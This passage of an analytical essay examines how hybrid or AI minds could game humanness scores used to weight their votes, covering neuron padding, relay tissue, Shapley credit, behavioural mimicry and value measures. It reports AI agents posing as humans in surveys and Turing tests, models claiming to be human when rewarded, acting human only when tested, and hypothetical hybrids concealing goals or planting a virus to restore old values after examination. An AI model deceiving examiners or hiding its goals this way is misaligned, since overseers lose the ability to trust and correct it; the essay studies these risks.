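The hybrid can raise its score in two ways without changing any of its thoughts. It can grow another 70 billion human neurons in tanks and keep them alive without connecting them to anything. It then has 100 billion human neurons out of 170 billion parts, and scores 59 per cent. Alternatively, its engineers can merge its 70 billion artificial units into 20 billion larger ones that do the same work. Its human neurons then make up 30 billion of its 50 billion parts, or 60 per cent.

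Merging is the more dangerous trick at the top of the scale. To reach 90 per cent by padding, the hybrid needs 600 billion idle neurons, about seven human brains' worth. Merging achieves the same score by regrouping its hardware into 3.3 billion units, and could continue until there was one enormous unit and a score of almost 100 per cent. This is possible because the manufacturer can choose what counts as one artificial unit, a choice it doesn't have with neurons, which are biologically defined.

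Padding on this scale isn't possible yet, but a small version is already for sale. The Australian company Cortical Labs makes the CL1, a box that keeps human neurons alive on a chip and connects them to software. HotHardware's *Cortical Labs Ships $35K Bio-Computer With Human Brain Cells For AI Research* lists the price as $35,000, or $20,000 each for a rack of 30, with 800,000 neurons per box. The hybrid would therefore need 87,500 boxes, costing $1.75 billion at the rack price. The neurons live for up to six months, according to Cortical Labs, so the hybrid would have to keep replacing them for as long as the examiners kept checking.

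Nobody has close to that many boxes. In August 2026, NUS Medicine (2026), the medical school of the National University of Singapore, announced a rack of 20, which it called the first independently operated rack of its kind. At 800,000 neurons per box, the rack holds 16 million, or about 0.02 per cent of what the hybrid needs. Growing larger pieces of tissue is also hard. *Organoids*, a review of small brain-like tissues grown from stem cells, reports that they develop dead cores because too little oxygen and too few nutrients reach them. *Induced pluripotent stem cell reprogramming* reports that facilities able to make stem-cell products to medical standards are extremely scarce, and *Clinical translation of human iPSC technologies* puts the cost of a single medical-grade cell line for one patient at more than $100,000.

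But most of these limits apply when the tissue has to function. A patient needs medical-grade cells that can safely join a brain, while a hybrid that only needs a higher cell count can use research-grade cells in thousands of flat dishes, where they don't develop dead cores. Other cell types can be grown in large numbers. *Progress and challenges in transplantation of human pluripotent stem cell derived cardiomyocytes* describes tanks that produce 1.5 to 2 billion heart cells per litre. If neurons could ever be grown at that density, 70 billion would take 35 to 47 litres.

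A small mind can already afford to pad its score, because the score depends on the proportion of its units that are human neurons, not the number. A hybrid with 3 million human neurons and 7 million artificial units also scores 30 per cent, and adding only 7 million human neurons would raise that to 59 per cent. Nine CL1s would supply them and would cost $315,000 to buy, but TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells* reports that Cortical Labs rents remote access to one for $300 a week. If the examiners read the score once and accept rented tissue, renting nine for that week would cost $2,700.

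Trying to avoid the argument about units by measuring something physical, such as the share of a mind's energy that goes to human tissue, would be worse. Cortical Labs says each CL1 uses about 25 watts, as Stan (2026) reports in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*. A human brain uses about 20. Measured by energy, a CL1's 800,000 neurons would count for more than a person's 86 billion, because its life support and electronics use power too. A hybrid could also raise its human share of energy use by buying more efficient chips.

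### Tissue that does work

The natural fix is to count only tissue that does some of the mind's work. Padding then doesn't raise the score, and neither does merging units, because the hardware still does the same work. This requires dividing credit between parts that work together, and the standard method comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. It adds the parts of a mind one at a time and measures how much better the mind works when a given part is added. The part's Shapley value is the average of that improvement over every possible order.

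Let a fully working mind be worth 1 and a mind that can do nothing be worth 0. If tissue handles 30 per cent of a hybrid's tasks alone and the hardware handles the other 70 per cent alone, the tissue adds 0.3 whether it is counted before or after the hardware. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.3, correctly matching its share of the tasks. Idle tissue adds nothing in either order, so its value is 0 no matter how much of it there is.

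Suppose the hardware does all the thinking, but its owner sends every output through a small relay of living neurons, and the hybrid cannot speak or move without it. If the relay is added first, it contributes 0, since there is no thinking to pass on. If the hardware is added first, the mind can't act, so it is worth 0 until the relay raises its value to 1. The relay's Shapley value is the average of its contributions in the two orders, so it gets half the credit for the mind despite doing none of the thinking.

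The owner can improve on this by choosing how to divide the mind into parts. If the mind consists of nine tissue relays in a row and one machine, it needs all ten parts, so only the last to arrive adds any value. Each part is equally likely to be last, so each is worth a tenth and the tissue gets nine-tenths in total. Adding a spare machine also helps. With one relay and two machines, either of which can do all the thinking, the relay adds 1 unless it arrives first. That happens in a third of the orders, so the relay is worth two-thirds.

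| Arrangement | Credit that goes to human tissue |
| --- | --- |
| Tissue does 30% of the tasks, hardware does 70% | 30% |
| Idle tissue, hardware does everything | 0% |
| One tissue relay, one machine | 50% |
| One tissue relay, one machine and a spare | 67% |
| Nine tissue relays in a row, one machine | 90% |

Examiners can prevent the last two results by treating all the tissue as one part and all the hardware as another. That brings the relay back to 50 per cent, but no lower. The calculation is correct, because a Shapley value measures how much the result depends on a part, not how much thinking the part does. The relay is essential to the result, just as a healthy person's motor neurons are essential to everything she does.

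Biologists have already built something close to the relay. Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022), in *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, put small pieces of lab-grown human cortex into the brains of rats three to seven days old. Scans about two months later showed grafts in 81 per cent of 72 animals, and the grafts grew ninefold in volume over three months. Rat and human neurons formed connections in both directions. When the researchers moved the rats' whiskers, about 54 per cent of the tracked human cells fired more.

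They then tested whether the human tissue could affect a rat's behaviour. In nine rats, the grafted neurons carried a protein that made them fire in response to blue light. The researchers shone blue or red light into the graft through an optical fibre, and gave the rat water if it licked during the blue light. After 15 days, 89 per cent of these rats had learned to lick more for blue than for red. None of nine control rats, whose grafts lacked the light-sensitive protein, had done so. The rat's own brain learned the task and controlled the licking, but the signal reached it through human cells. On this task, the graft and the rat's brain would each have a Shapley value of about one half, though the graft contributed little more than an on-off signal. The rats presumably ate, slept and explored without needing the graft, so its share of all their behaviour would be far smaller. An owner who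 wanted a high score would build a hybrid that could do nothing without its human cells.

Neurons on chips can improve at a task as well as pass a signal along. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues connected human or mouse cortical cells to a simple version of the video game Pong (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022). Eight electrodes gave the cells the position of the ball, and the cells' activity in other regions moved the paddle. A hit brought a brief, predictable pulse, and a miss brought four seconds of unpredictable stimulation. The team ran 399 sessions, including controls with no cells, with cells that received no information about the ball, and with random noise moving the paddle. Only the cultures that received information about the ball kept it in play longer as the session went on. Human cells began worse than mouse cells and ended slightly better.

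A hybrid's human cells do real work, but it is hard to call it human work when mouse cells do it nearly as well. A designer who credits the hybrid for what its tissue does would have to decide whether the cells' human origin matters when other cells, or a few lines of code, would do the same job.

Later work with the CL1 directly tested for passive relays. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) had 26 cultures steer a simulated agent towards food on a six-by-six grid. They sent the same signal to every input electrode in the centre of the chip and read the agent's moves from three regions equally far from the centre. A culture that merely spread the signal outwards would have steered no better than chance, with 33 per cent of moves correct. Between the first round and the fifth, accuracy rose from 39 to 53 per cent among the best-performing 1 per cent, and from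 35 to 42 per cent among the best 10 per cent. Some of the best performers were probably just lucky, but the figures are evidence that some cultures changed the signal usefully.

The test works because the researchers designed the inputs and outputs and had no interest in exaggerating what the tissue did. In a hybrid, the owner designs them, and could train the relay to turn each signal into a different pattern and have a chip on the far side reverse the change. The tissue would then pass a test for changing the signal while contributing nothing to the hybrid's thinking.

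Designers might refuse credit to any tissue that a wire or chip could replace. This would exclude most relays, but everyone else could lose credit too. If someone built implants that could do the work of Ines's remaining tissue, that tissue would lose its credit before any of it was replaced. A baseline human's whole brain would also lose its credit once hardware could do everything a brain does.

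Measuring how much work each part does is also intrusive. To calculate Shapley values exactly, examiners have to know how well the mind works with every possible combination of parts. Ten parts have 1,024 combinations, and testing many of them would mean switching off living regions of Ines's brain.

### What an inspector can see

The best defence of substrate measures is that tissue is at least physical, so examiners can weigh it, scan it and sequence its genes. Rehearsal could help a hybrid pass a behavioural test but would not give it neurons.

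The rat experiments partly support this. Revah and colleagues could see the human grafts on scans of living animals, and the volumes they measured matched those from brain slices taken after death. But they note that electrical recordings alone cannot identify a neuron's species. To confirm that a signal came from a human cell, they had to make the human cells sensitive to light before the transplant and watch which ones responded. An inspector examining a finished hybrid could measure how much human tissue it has far more easily than what that tissue does.

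Even published neuron counts vary. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026) gives about 800,000 neurons for a CL1 culture, as HotHardware does. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026) gives about 8 million, and Zhou and colleagues put 200,000 neurons on each of their mixed-culture chips. Some of the difference may come from different ways of preparing the cells. Depending on which figure is right, the hybrid's 70 billion extra neurons could cost from $175 million to $7 billion. An examiner would need a more reliable count before using it to allocate votes.

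Inspection would catch a hybrid that reported neurons it didn't have or passed off pig neurons as human. Padding is harder to catch because it involves no lie. The 70 billion neurons are alive and human, they belong to the hybrid, and every scan will confirm this. An inspector could look for tissue with no connections, but the owner can add a few. Such a thin connection would not look unusual, since CL1 cultures exchange signals with their hardware through only 60 electrodes, or one for about every 13,000 neurons.

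### Who gains and who loses

DNA and cell counts fail the first test because they are very easy to raise. Padding a neuron count is expensive today for a large mind but cheap for a small one, and merging units takes only engineering. A measure of how much work the tissue does is harder to game, but a very small amount of tissue can still get halfway up the scale by acting as a relay.

Substrate measures do worst on the test of whether gaming changes what a being wants, because a hybrid can add idle neurons without changing its wishes. Tissue that takes part in its thinking is more likely to change those wishes, since the rats' grafts affected their behaviour and the mice with human glia learned differently. A hybrid that wants to keep its values therefore has a reason to choose idle neurons or the relay over tissue that might really make it more human.

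Examiners can easily detect missing or mislabelled tissue, but it is hard for them to detect tissue that is present and serves no purpose. They could watch for sudden growth shortly before a reading, or for neurons that disappear afterwards, but ordinary medical treatment could also cause either pattern.

One advantage of a substrate measure is that it doesn't mark down infants or people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease. They all score 1, because every working part of their brains is human tissue. Ines scores only 0.4, and an upload would do worst. An upload is a person whose brain has been copied into software in enough detail for the mind to carry on, which nobody has done yet. She might remember her childhood, love her children and want everything she wanted the week before, but she would still score 0 for cells, neurons and work, and she would have no DNA to test. Buying a relay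 would raise her score for work to one half. That would be gaming, but it would also bring her score closer to what most people who knew her would think she deserved.

The added tissue may have interests as well. Kagan and colleagues called their cultures sentient only in the narrow sense that they respond to sensory impressions, and a dish that plays Pong may feel nothing at all. *Playing Brains*, an article on the ethics of that experiment, puts each culture at about a million cells. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* discusses whether such a network could be conscious. The hybrid's added tissue is 70,000 times larger than one of those cultures, and neurons that do nothing for the hybrid can still be active, since cultured neurons fire without outside signals. In separate dishes, they may have little moral significance. If the hybrid grew them as one connected mass because that was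 cheaper, it would own something nearly the size of a human brain, which might have a better claim to the extra votes than the hybrid does.

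## How easily can a measure of behaviour be gamed?

An upload would score much higher on a behavioural measure than on a substrate measure. To measure behaviour, examiners would record a being's choices, mistakes, reaction times and conversation, compare them with records from baseline humans, and give a higher score for a closer match.

### Comparing methods as well as results

The simplest comparison would use results, such as the share of questions a being gets right, but a mind can get the same results as a person by very different methods. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues therefore recorded both how well people and machines did and how they went about each task (*Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, 2026). They gave 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology, to 97 people and three AI models released in 2025. In a gambling game, they noted whether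 a player stayed with a deck of cards after a win and left it after a loss. In memory tasks, they noted which items a participant forgot, because people tend to remember the beginning and end of a list best.

On 13 of the tasks, the AI models did about as well as the people. The researchers trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a classifier rates a random human as more human than a random machine. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1. On those 13 tasks, classifiers given only the results averaged 0.55, while those given the methods averaged 0.88. Three of the four authors work for a company called Proof of Human, which has an interest in such tests. The models also had no special training in imitating people, so the 0.88 doesn't show how well the classifiers would detect models that had been trained to do so.

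### The most any test can do

When a mind tries to game the measure, the total variation distance (TV) between its behaviour and human behaviour limits how well any test can tell them apart. TV is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of anything an examiner might look for, such as a failed memory task followed by a joke about it. It is 0 if the two groups behave identically and 1 if they never behave alike.

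If TV is 0.2, the share of imitators that a test catches can exceed the share of baseline humans it wrongly fails by at most 20 percentage points. In the earlier world of 900 humans and 100 hybrids, a test that wrongly failed 9 humans could catch at most 21 hybrids on average. To catch 90 hybrids, it would have to fail at least 630 humans. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, average the best possible catch rate over every rate of wrongly failed humans, which gives

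AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

At a TV of 0.2, the bound is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, so even a perfect examiner would rate the imitator as the more human of the two about a third of the time. For an AUROC of 0.9, TV has to be at least 0.55. Sadasivan and colleagues were writing about text, but the bound holds for any two distributions. They also estimated that the output of larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, was closer to human text than the output of smaller versions.

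Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that examiners can collect more than one sample. Suppose baseline humans answer yes to a question 60 per cent of the time and imitators 40 per cent, so TV is 0.2. One answer is weak evidence, but 25 independent questions of this kind give an AUROC of about 0.93, and 100 give more than 0.99. Enough samples will expose any imperfect imitation, though the number needed grows with the inverse square of TV. If the imitators narrow the gap to 51 per cent against 49, the examiner needs about 2,500 questions to match the earlier result from 25. In one of the paper's experiments, giving a simple detector two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

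The two results are compatible because TV can also measure the distance between whole collections of answers, and that distance grows as the collections get longer. But the basic version of the reply assumes that each sample is drawn independently from human behaviour in general. Chakraborty and colleagues show that examiners need more samples when the samples depend on one another. A thousand answers from one person are strongly dependent because she has her own habits, and a long enough record would prove that she isn't an average human either. A fair examiner would therefore have to ask whether the whole record could have come from some human.

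A hybrid that chose an ordinary human character and kept to it perfectly could pass that test however long it lasted. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that human behaviour is very hard to match exactly because people are so diverse. This diversity is a problem for a system that has to reproduce everybody, but it helps a hybrid that only has to pass as one person. Long observation still helps the examiners, because it gives the hybrid more chances to do something no human would do.

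### Pretending to be worse

Human psychology includes limits and biases, so an enhanced being that wants a high score often has to perform worse than it can. This favours the gamer, because it is usually easier to hide an ability than to fake one. Ines can hide the speed her implant gives her by pausing before she answers a sum, but someone without the implant can't fake that speed. Spence's condition may even be reversed here, with the less human mind finding the signal easier to produce.

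Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that fills in online surveys while posing as a person. Its instructions, about 500 words long, were to keep to an assigned character and copy human limitations. The software around it added plausible typing errors, mouse movements and reading times. Some surveys include tasks meant to expose machines because they are easy for an AI and hard for most people, such as writing a program in FORTRAN or quoting the US Constitution exactly. The agent declined 97.7 per cent of these tasks. It also passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of ordinary attention checks.

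The agent did less well when it had to pretend to be partly ignorant. It identified 74.8 per cent of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person. It did adjust for education, scoring 30 per cent when playing characters who had not finished high school and 95.5 per cent when playing those with a postgraduate degree. Making a believable number of mistakes is harder than refusing a task because the agent has to know how many mistakes people make.

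Psychologists use this weakness to catch people who feign memory loss. They might show someone 50 pictures, then 50 pairs that each contain one of those pictures and a new one, and ask which picture in each pair is familiar. A person who remembers nothing will get about 25 right by guessing. Someone who guesses will score 15 or less only about once in 300 attempts, so a person who scores that low probably recognised the pictures and chose wrongly on purpose. Other tests look difficult but are easy even for most people with real memory problems, and people who are pretending often do too badly on them.

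These methods work best on people who don't know how real patients perform. A hybrid could learn from a century of research what baseline humans forget and how long they take to answer, but it would still need to make the right kind of mistake. For example, people who misremember a string of digits often swap two of them, so a hybrid that replaced digits at random would make the right number of errors in the wrong pattern.

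### Typing errors and good manners

Mistakes also help machines pass as human in conversation. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Turing test by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in which a judge chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. The first two studies used 126 students and 158 people recruited online, and each conversation lasted five minutes. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. In a later study with 205 people and 15-minute conversations, judges chose GPT-5 over the real person 59 per cent of the time. Judges tended to treat spelling mistakes and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human.

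GPT-4.5 won only 36 per cent of the time without a character to play. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen's explanation that the models can appear human but are less able to work out what that would take. If designers published a humanness score, they would be working that out for every hybrid.

A score that relied on these judges would also have put GPT-4.5 above the people it was imitating. The judges were wrong far more often than chance, so they had noticed a difference, and an examiner who knew this could have done well by reversing their verdicts. A hybrid could prevent that by toning down its imitation. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Turing test in Finnish, reversing the verdicts would not have helped. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, although the researchers had expected the Finnish language and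 culture to make imitation harder. With so few games, the study might have missed a modest advantage for the judges.

Examiners could add tasks other than conversation. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) covers tasks such as word association, captioning images, judging colours and predicting where people look. It compared 636 people with 37 AI systems in 72,191 tests and concluded that the systems were approaching the ability to pass as human.

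A personality questionnaire is another candidate, but job applicants have long been able to improve their results by giving the answers an employer wants. Westwood's agent completed three such scales and gave consistent answers even when a question reversed the wording of an earlier one. Its main error was that it never agreed with two of the statements on a scale that measures a taste for chaos, probably because of its safety training. Westwood found that a small change to the instructions fixed this, but left the original result in the paper. A hybrid trying to look human has to admit to an ordinary number of faults rather than try to look better than average, as a job applicant does.

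### Learning human mistakes from data

A gamer who doesn't know how people go wrong can learn it from examples. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on more than 10 million choices that people made in over 160 psychology experiments. The model often predicts people's choices better than models psychologists designed for a particular kind of task.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition. Centaur proposes no mental mechanisms, and the same method would probably work on any data with enough statistical regularity, human or not. This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind. It is also a problem for a behavioural measure, because a hybrid could acquire the behaviour without any of the psychology that produces it in people.

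Rmus and colleagues tested Centaur on three of their tasks and measured how many standard deviations each model's habits were from the human average. The three ordinary AI models were between 1.07 and 1.65 away, and Centaur was 0.44 away. A classifier classified Centaur as human in 44 per cent of runs, compared with 20 per cent or less for the others.

The researchers then trained further models to pass. Models that learned to copy people's individual choices on a task came within 0.40 of the human average, and models that also trained directly on the habits being measured came within 0.22. If a habit follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a gap of 0.22 gives an AUROC of only 0.56 for that habit alone. But the training carried over poorly to tasks the models had not practised, where the two methods left gaps of 0.62 and 0.66. A hybrid can therefore prepare very well for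 a test it knows, but needs a much more general understanding of people to do as well on unfamiliar tasks.

Reaction times may be a less safe measure than they seem, because a hybrid may have complete control over them, while people have little. In *Of Bots and Men*, Link, Özüdoğru and colleagues had an AI agent do an online reading task in which people build a sentence by choosing each next word from a pair. The agent's average speed and accuracy were close to those of humans, but it exaggerated the slowdown that people show at the end of a sentence and did not show another slowdown that theory predicts. Classifiers that combined several measures caught every run by the agent. When the researchers told the agent to imitate people on all the measures they were using, they still caught 90 per cent of its runs.

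Repeated revision can produce a better imitation. *An AI agent can complete the Attention Network Test* describes an agent whose makers revised it seven times, studying its output after each attempt. The final version scored within the range of 796 people on all three measures of attention, but its reaction times still fell into two clusters, and each time depended too much on the previous one. The paper suggests that the effort required will keep such agents rare for now, and *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* argues that building a bot for a single task would not be economic. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* responds with videos of bots that complete three standard tasks and were built using only written instructions. In any case, the argument about cost concerns the small payments people get for taking part in experiments, and a laboratory that wanted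 a larger share of a superintelligence's decisions could afford far more than seven revisions.

### Living the part

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a single survey's checks is much easier than keeping up an identity on a platform that tracks its members across surveys. One of them works for such a platform, Prolific, and another used to advise it, but the distinction is a good one. Current AI models often recognise tests, and a hybrid that can tell when it is being tested only has to act human during the test.

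If the examiners used ten years of ordinary life instead, a hybrid such as Ines would have to hide her implant's effects every day, getting sums wrong at work and pretending to forget the names of people she met at parties. In the earlier model, a longer reading raises k, because an implant is much less useful to someone who must always hide its effects from others. Ines could still use it when alone, so the examiners would have to watch her at home as well. They would also need similar records from baseline humans for comparison, and few people would agree to be watched so closely.

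If the hybrid pretends for long enough, it becomes unclear whether it is still pretending. Suppose it starts to speak more slowly and admit to forgetting things purely to raise its score. Twenty years later it has a job, old friends and settled habits, and it hardly thinks about the score. People acquire much of their character in a similar way. Children copy adults, and people who move abroad copy their neighbours until the new manners come naturally, so it would be strange to hold the hybrid's first motive against it for ever.

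The hybrid can reasonably be said to have been gaming the score for twenty years if it would go back to its old ways as soon as the score no longer mattered. If it would carry on as before, the behaviour is now its own. Examiners can't easily find out which is true, because a hybrid would suspect that any announcement about abolishing the score was part of the test.

The number of years does not settle the question either. A person who plays a part uses the same brain for everything else, so the part tends to change her. A hybrid could have a separate program, a descendant of Centaur, choose its words and gestures, and after fifty years its own mind might be unchanged. Miller and colleagues' hopeful case, in which the easiest way to show the symptom is to acquire the quality, therefore fits a being with one mind better than a being that can leave its behaviour to a separate program.

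Rmus and colleagues' results suggest that a narrow mask would fail in unfamiliar situations. To last for decades, it would have to respond believably to bereavement, boredom and new kinds of joke. A program that could do this might be the most human part of the hybrid, in which case it is hard to see why the mind behind it should get the extra weight.

### Who would lose weight by mistake

On the first yardstick, how hard the score is to raise, a behavioural measure does badly if hybrids know the tasks and better if the tasks are unfamiliar or the observation is long. Gaming it does little to change what a being wants, at least when the performance is short. In another of Westwood's experiments, the agent could keep up a believable character while pursuing someone else's goal. It had instructions to favour one American party while still reporting its character's own party truthfully. Under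 the pro-Republican instruction, the share of its characters who supported the Republican candidate for president in 2028 rose from 38 to 97 per cent, but the share who called themselves Democrats stayed about the same.

Asking a being whether it is pretending won't reliably show whether it is. In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne tested eight leading AI models and found that seven claimed to be human when a task rewarded it, without any instruction to lie. Link and colleagues' classifiers did much better, but only after training on examples from the agent as well as from people. An earlier classifier, trained only on human data, caught every run by the agent, but only 35 per cent of the participants it flagged were agents. Examiners who had never met a particular kind of hybrid would be in the same position, because they would know only what humans are like.

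Researchers have already mistaken people for bots. One group suspected bots in its data because of unusual reaction times. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* compared the data with results from a similar offline task and found the suspicion groundless, and the group later accepted that its markers were not enough to identify bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an investigation that traced bot-like survey responses to people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money.

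A behavioural measure could give low scores to the same people, along with many autistic people, people with amnesia, and memory champions whose recall looks artificial. If it wrongly failed 1 per cent of eight billion baseline humans, 80 million people would count for less in the aggregate. People could also cause such errors deliberately, because lowering others' scores increases their own share of the total weight. Sadasivan and colleagues describe how a teacher could frame a student for using AI. One kind of detector keeps a database of everything an AI model has written. The teacher asks the model to paraphrase the student's essay, the paraphrase goes into the database, and the detector flags the original as a match.

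Designers could protect all these people by giving every baseline human a score of 1 without a test. They would then need another way to identify baseline humans, and the obvious one is to scan for hardware, which brings back the substrate measure. The exemption would also not cover Ines after her first implant. Under a purely behavioural measure, she might have scored lowest just after her stroke, when her brain was still entirely human, and gained weight when the surgeons replaced part of it.

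## How easily can a measure of values be gamed?

Examiners who relied on a being's own account of its values would be measuring its behaviour, and a hybrid can claim to love fairness as easily as it can fake a typing error. The values it actually holds are harder to hide. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) point out in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that an agent's choices keep revealing its goals unless it is willing to act against them. Agents could also let a program inspect their code and disclose only their goals.

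Some beings would still try to hide their values. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) models agents whose ability to conceal or feign preferences evolves along with their preferences. In that model, an efficient outcome is stable only if an agent would gain less by deviating from it than it would effectively lose by deceiving. By the same logic, the more a vote is worth, the larger that loss has to be. If the AI could read every being's values without error, which is a generous assumption, a being could raise its score only by changing what it wants.

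### Why gaming might defeat itself

A hybrid might want to cover the world's deserts with computing hardware, which hardly any humans want. It could raise its score by ceasing to want this. The AI would then give the hybrid's wishes more weight, but they would no longer include covering the deserts. A hybrid that foresaw this would keep its values as they are, so a measure of values might need no other protection against gaming.

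This argument depends on agents protecting their goals. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how much the system wants it. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist talks it into wanting to burn them. By its original standards, the agent then behaves badly for the rest of its existence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls the motive to prevent this "goal-content integrity" and considers it in a sense more basic than survival, because a software agent can accept being replaced by a copy as long as the copy has the same goals.

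*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gave an early proof that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed that this result depends on how the agent judges its future. In its example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that every outcome satisfies perfectly. An agent that judges each future by the goals it will have at that time makes the change. An agent that doesn't foresee how the change will affect its later moves is indifferent. A "realistic" agent foresees the effect, judges it by its current goals and declines because the change would make it win fewer games. The paper proves that a realistic agent makes only changes that are harmless by its original goals.

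The proof assumes that the world responds to what an agent does and not to which goals it has. That is reasonable for a chess program whose code nobody else can see, but a value measure reads a being's goals and changes its weight accordingly. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström describe a case where an agent can't keep its old goals and just act as if it had new ones. A villain with a brain scanner will destroy everything the agent cares about unless the scan shows different goals. They expect an agent to change its goals when others can at least partly observe them, it cares how others treat it, and the change leaves it better off by its old standards. A value measure guarantees the first condition, and any being that wants more weight meets the second.

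Bostrom lists similar exceptions. An agent may change its goals to win the trust of others who can see them, or because others have preferences about its goals. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a very poor system might accept payment for changing its goals, and that a defeated one would give up some of its goals rather than be destroyed. A being scored by a measure of values can make a similar trade, giving up some of what it wants to gain influence in pursuing the rest.

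### Partial conversion

We can see when this bargain benefits a being by placing human values at 0 on a line and the most alien values at 1. A being at distance x from human values gets weight 1 − x. If the AI takes a weighted average of everyone's positions and the population is large, one being moves the result by an amount proportional to its pull, which is its weight times its distance, or x(1 − x).

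Pull is 0 at both ends of the line, because a being at 1 has no weight, and one at 0 has full weight but wants what the humans already want. So the self-defeat argument holds for complete conversion. But pull peaks at x = 0.5. If the desert hybrid starts at 0.9, its pull is 0.09. If it moderates to 0.5, perhaps by coming to want hardware on only some of the deserts, its pull rises to 0.25. This is an improvement by its original standards, because the average moves further towards the deserts.

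In the earlier world of 900 humans and 100 hybrids, with all humans at 0 and all hybrids at 0.9, the average is 0.010. If the hybrids move to 0.5, the average rises to 0.026.

A hybrid that starts at 0.3 has a pull of 0.21, and it too can reach 0.25 by moving to 0.5. This makes it more extreme and lowers its humanness score from 0.7 to 0.5. The move is manipulation, though not strictly gaming, and examiners who looked only for inflated scores would miss it.

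In both cases the being has to live with its new values. After moderating, the desert hybrid will also put its own time and money into a milder cause. Whether the extra weight is worth this depends on how much the hybrid could have achieved alone, which may be very little once a superintelligence is making the large decisions.

### Cosmetic conversion

Values also have many dimensions, and a being rarely cares about all of them equally. Suppose examiners count ten traits equally in the score, including attitudes to privacy, music, funerals and deserts. A hybrid that is completely unlike humans on all ten scores 0 and has no influence. If it cares only about deserts, it can adopt human values on the other nine traits and score 0.9. Its original wish about deserts then counts in the average with nine-tenths of a human's weight.

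If 100 hybrids do this in the same world, the average position on deserts moves from 0 to 0.091, more than three times as far as partial conversion moved it. Protecting their goals gives the hybrids no reason to refuse, because they lose nothing they care about by coming to like human music. Even Everitt and colleagues' theorem allows an agent to make changes that don't harm its original goals.

An examiner could respond by weighting each trait according to how much the being cares about it. The nine indifferent traits would then count for almost nothing, and the hybrid would score close to 0 again. To get back to 0.9, it would need nine human passions, each as strong as its wish about the deserts. These would normally compete with the deserts for its influence. But if it chose passions humanity already shares, such as those for clean water or healthy children, it would not need to bargain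 for them and could still use all its influence on the deserts.

### Temporary conversion

A being might also adopt human values completely after arranging to get its old ones back. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström imagine an AI that really changes its goals but first hides a computer virus near its code to restore the old ones later. The virus has to work without the AI's consent, because the changed AI would not want its old goals back.

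This works only if the AI reads the hybrid's wishes after setting its weight. If the AI does both at once, the converted hybrid gets full weight, but its values are human, so its pull is 0. If the AI reads the wishes later, or reads them again in a second round while keeping the old weight, the restored hybrid has a weight of 1 at a distance of 0.9. Its pull is then 0.9, ten times what it would have been without the conversion.

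| What the hybrid does | Pull before | Weight after | Distance after, on what it cares about | Pull after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Converts completely from 0.9 | 0.09 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Converts partly, from 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Changes nine traits out of ten | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Converts completely, then changes back after the weight is fixed | 0.09 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

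The biggest obstacle to the plan may be the converted hybrid, which might come to love human things and warn the examiners. In Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström's story, the changed AI spends considerable computing power looking for a virus that its past self might have planted, and briefly considers destroying itself to avoid changing back. The old self could get round this by erasing its memory of the plan and leaving a backup with the laboratory that built it. Even an accurate examination of the hybrid's mind would then miss the plan, because the backup is stored elsewhere. The laboratory would have to restore the old self from the backup against the hybrid's will, which the hybrid might by then regard as close to being killed.

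A less drastic precaution is for a being that changes its values to commit to refusing any later change that its original values would condemn. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström describe an AI that wants paperclips and adopts half of an ally's wish for thumbtacks. A stronger AI that hates paperclips then threatens both of them, and the first AI, judging by its new, mixed values, finds it worthwhile to start hating paperclips too. It agreed to both changes but ended up opposing its original goal. To prevent this, it needed to include the commitment in its first change. A hybrid could do the same when it moderates its values. An examiner who can read values could look for such commitments, which suggest that the being still regards its old goals as the real ones.

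### What voting theory adds

Voters who misreport their preferences face a similar choice. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that any rule that picks a winner from ranked ballots without using chance has at least one of three properties: one voter always decides, only two outcomes can ever win, or some voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting. In Baum's example, a voter's favourite has no chance and the other two options are tied, so the voter backs the better of those two.

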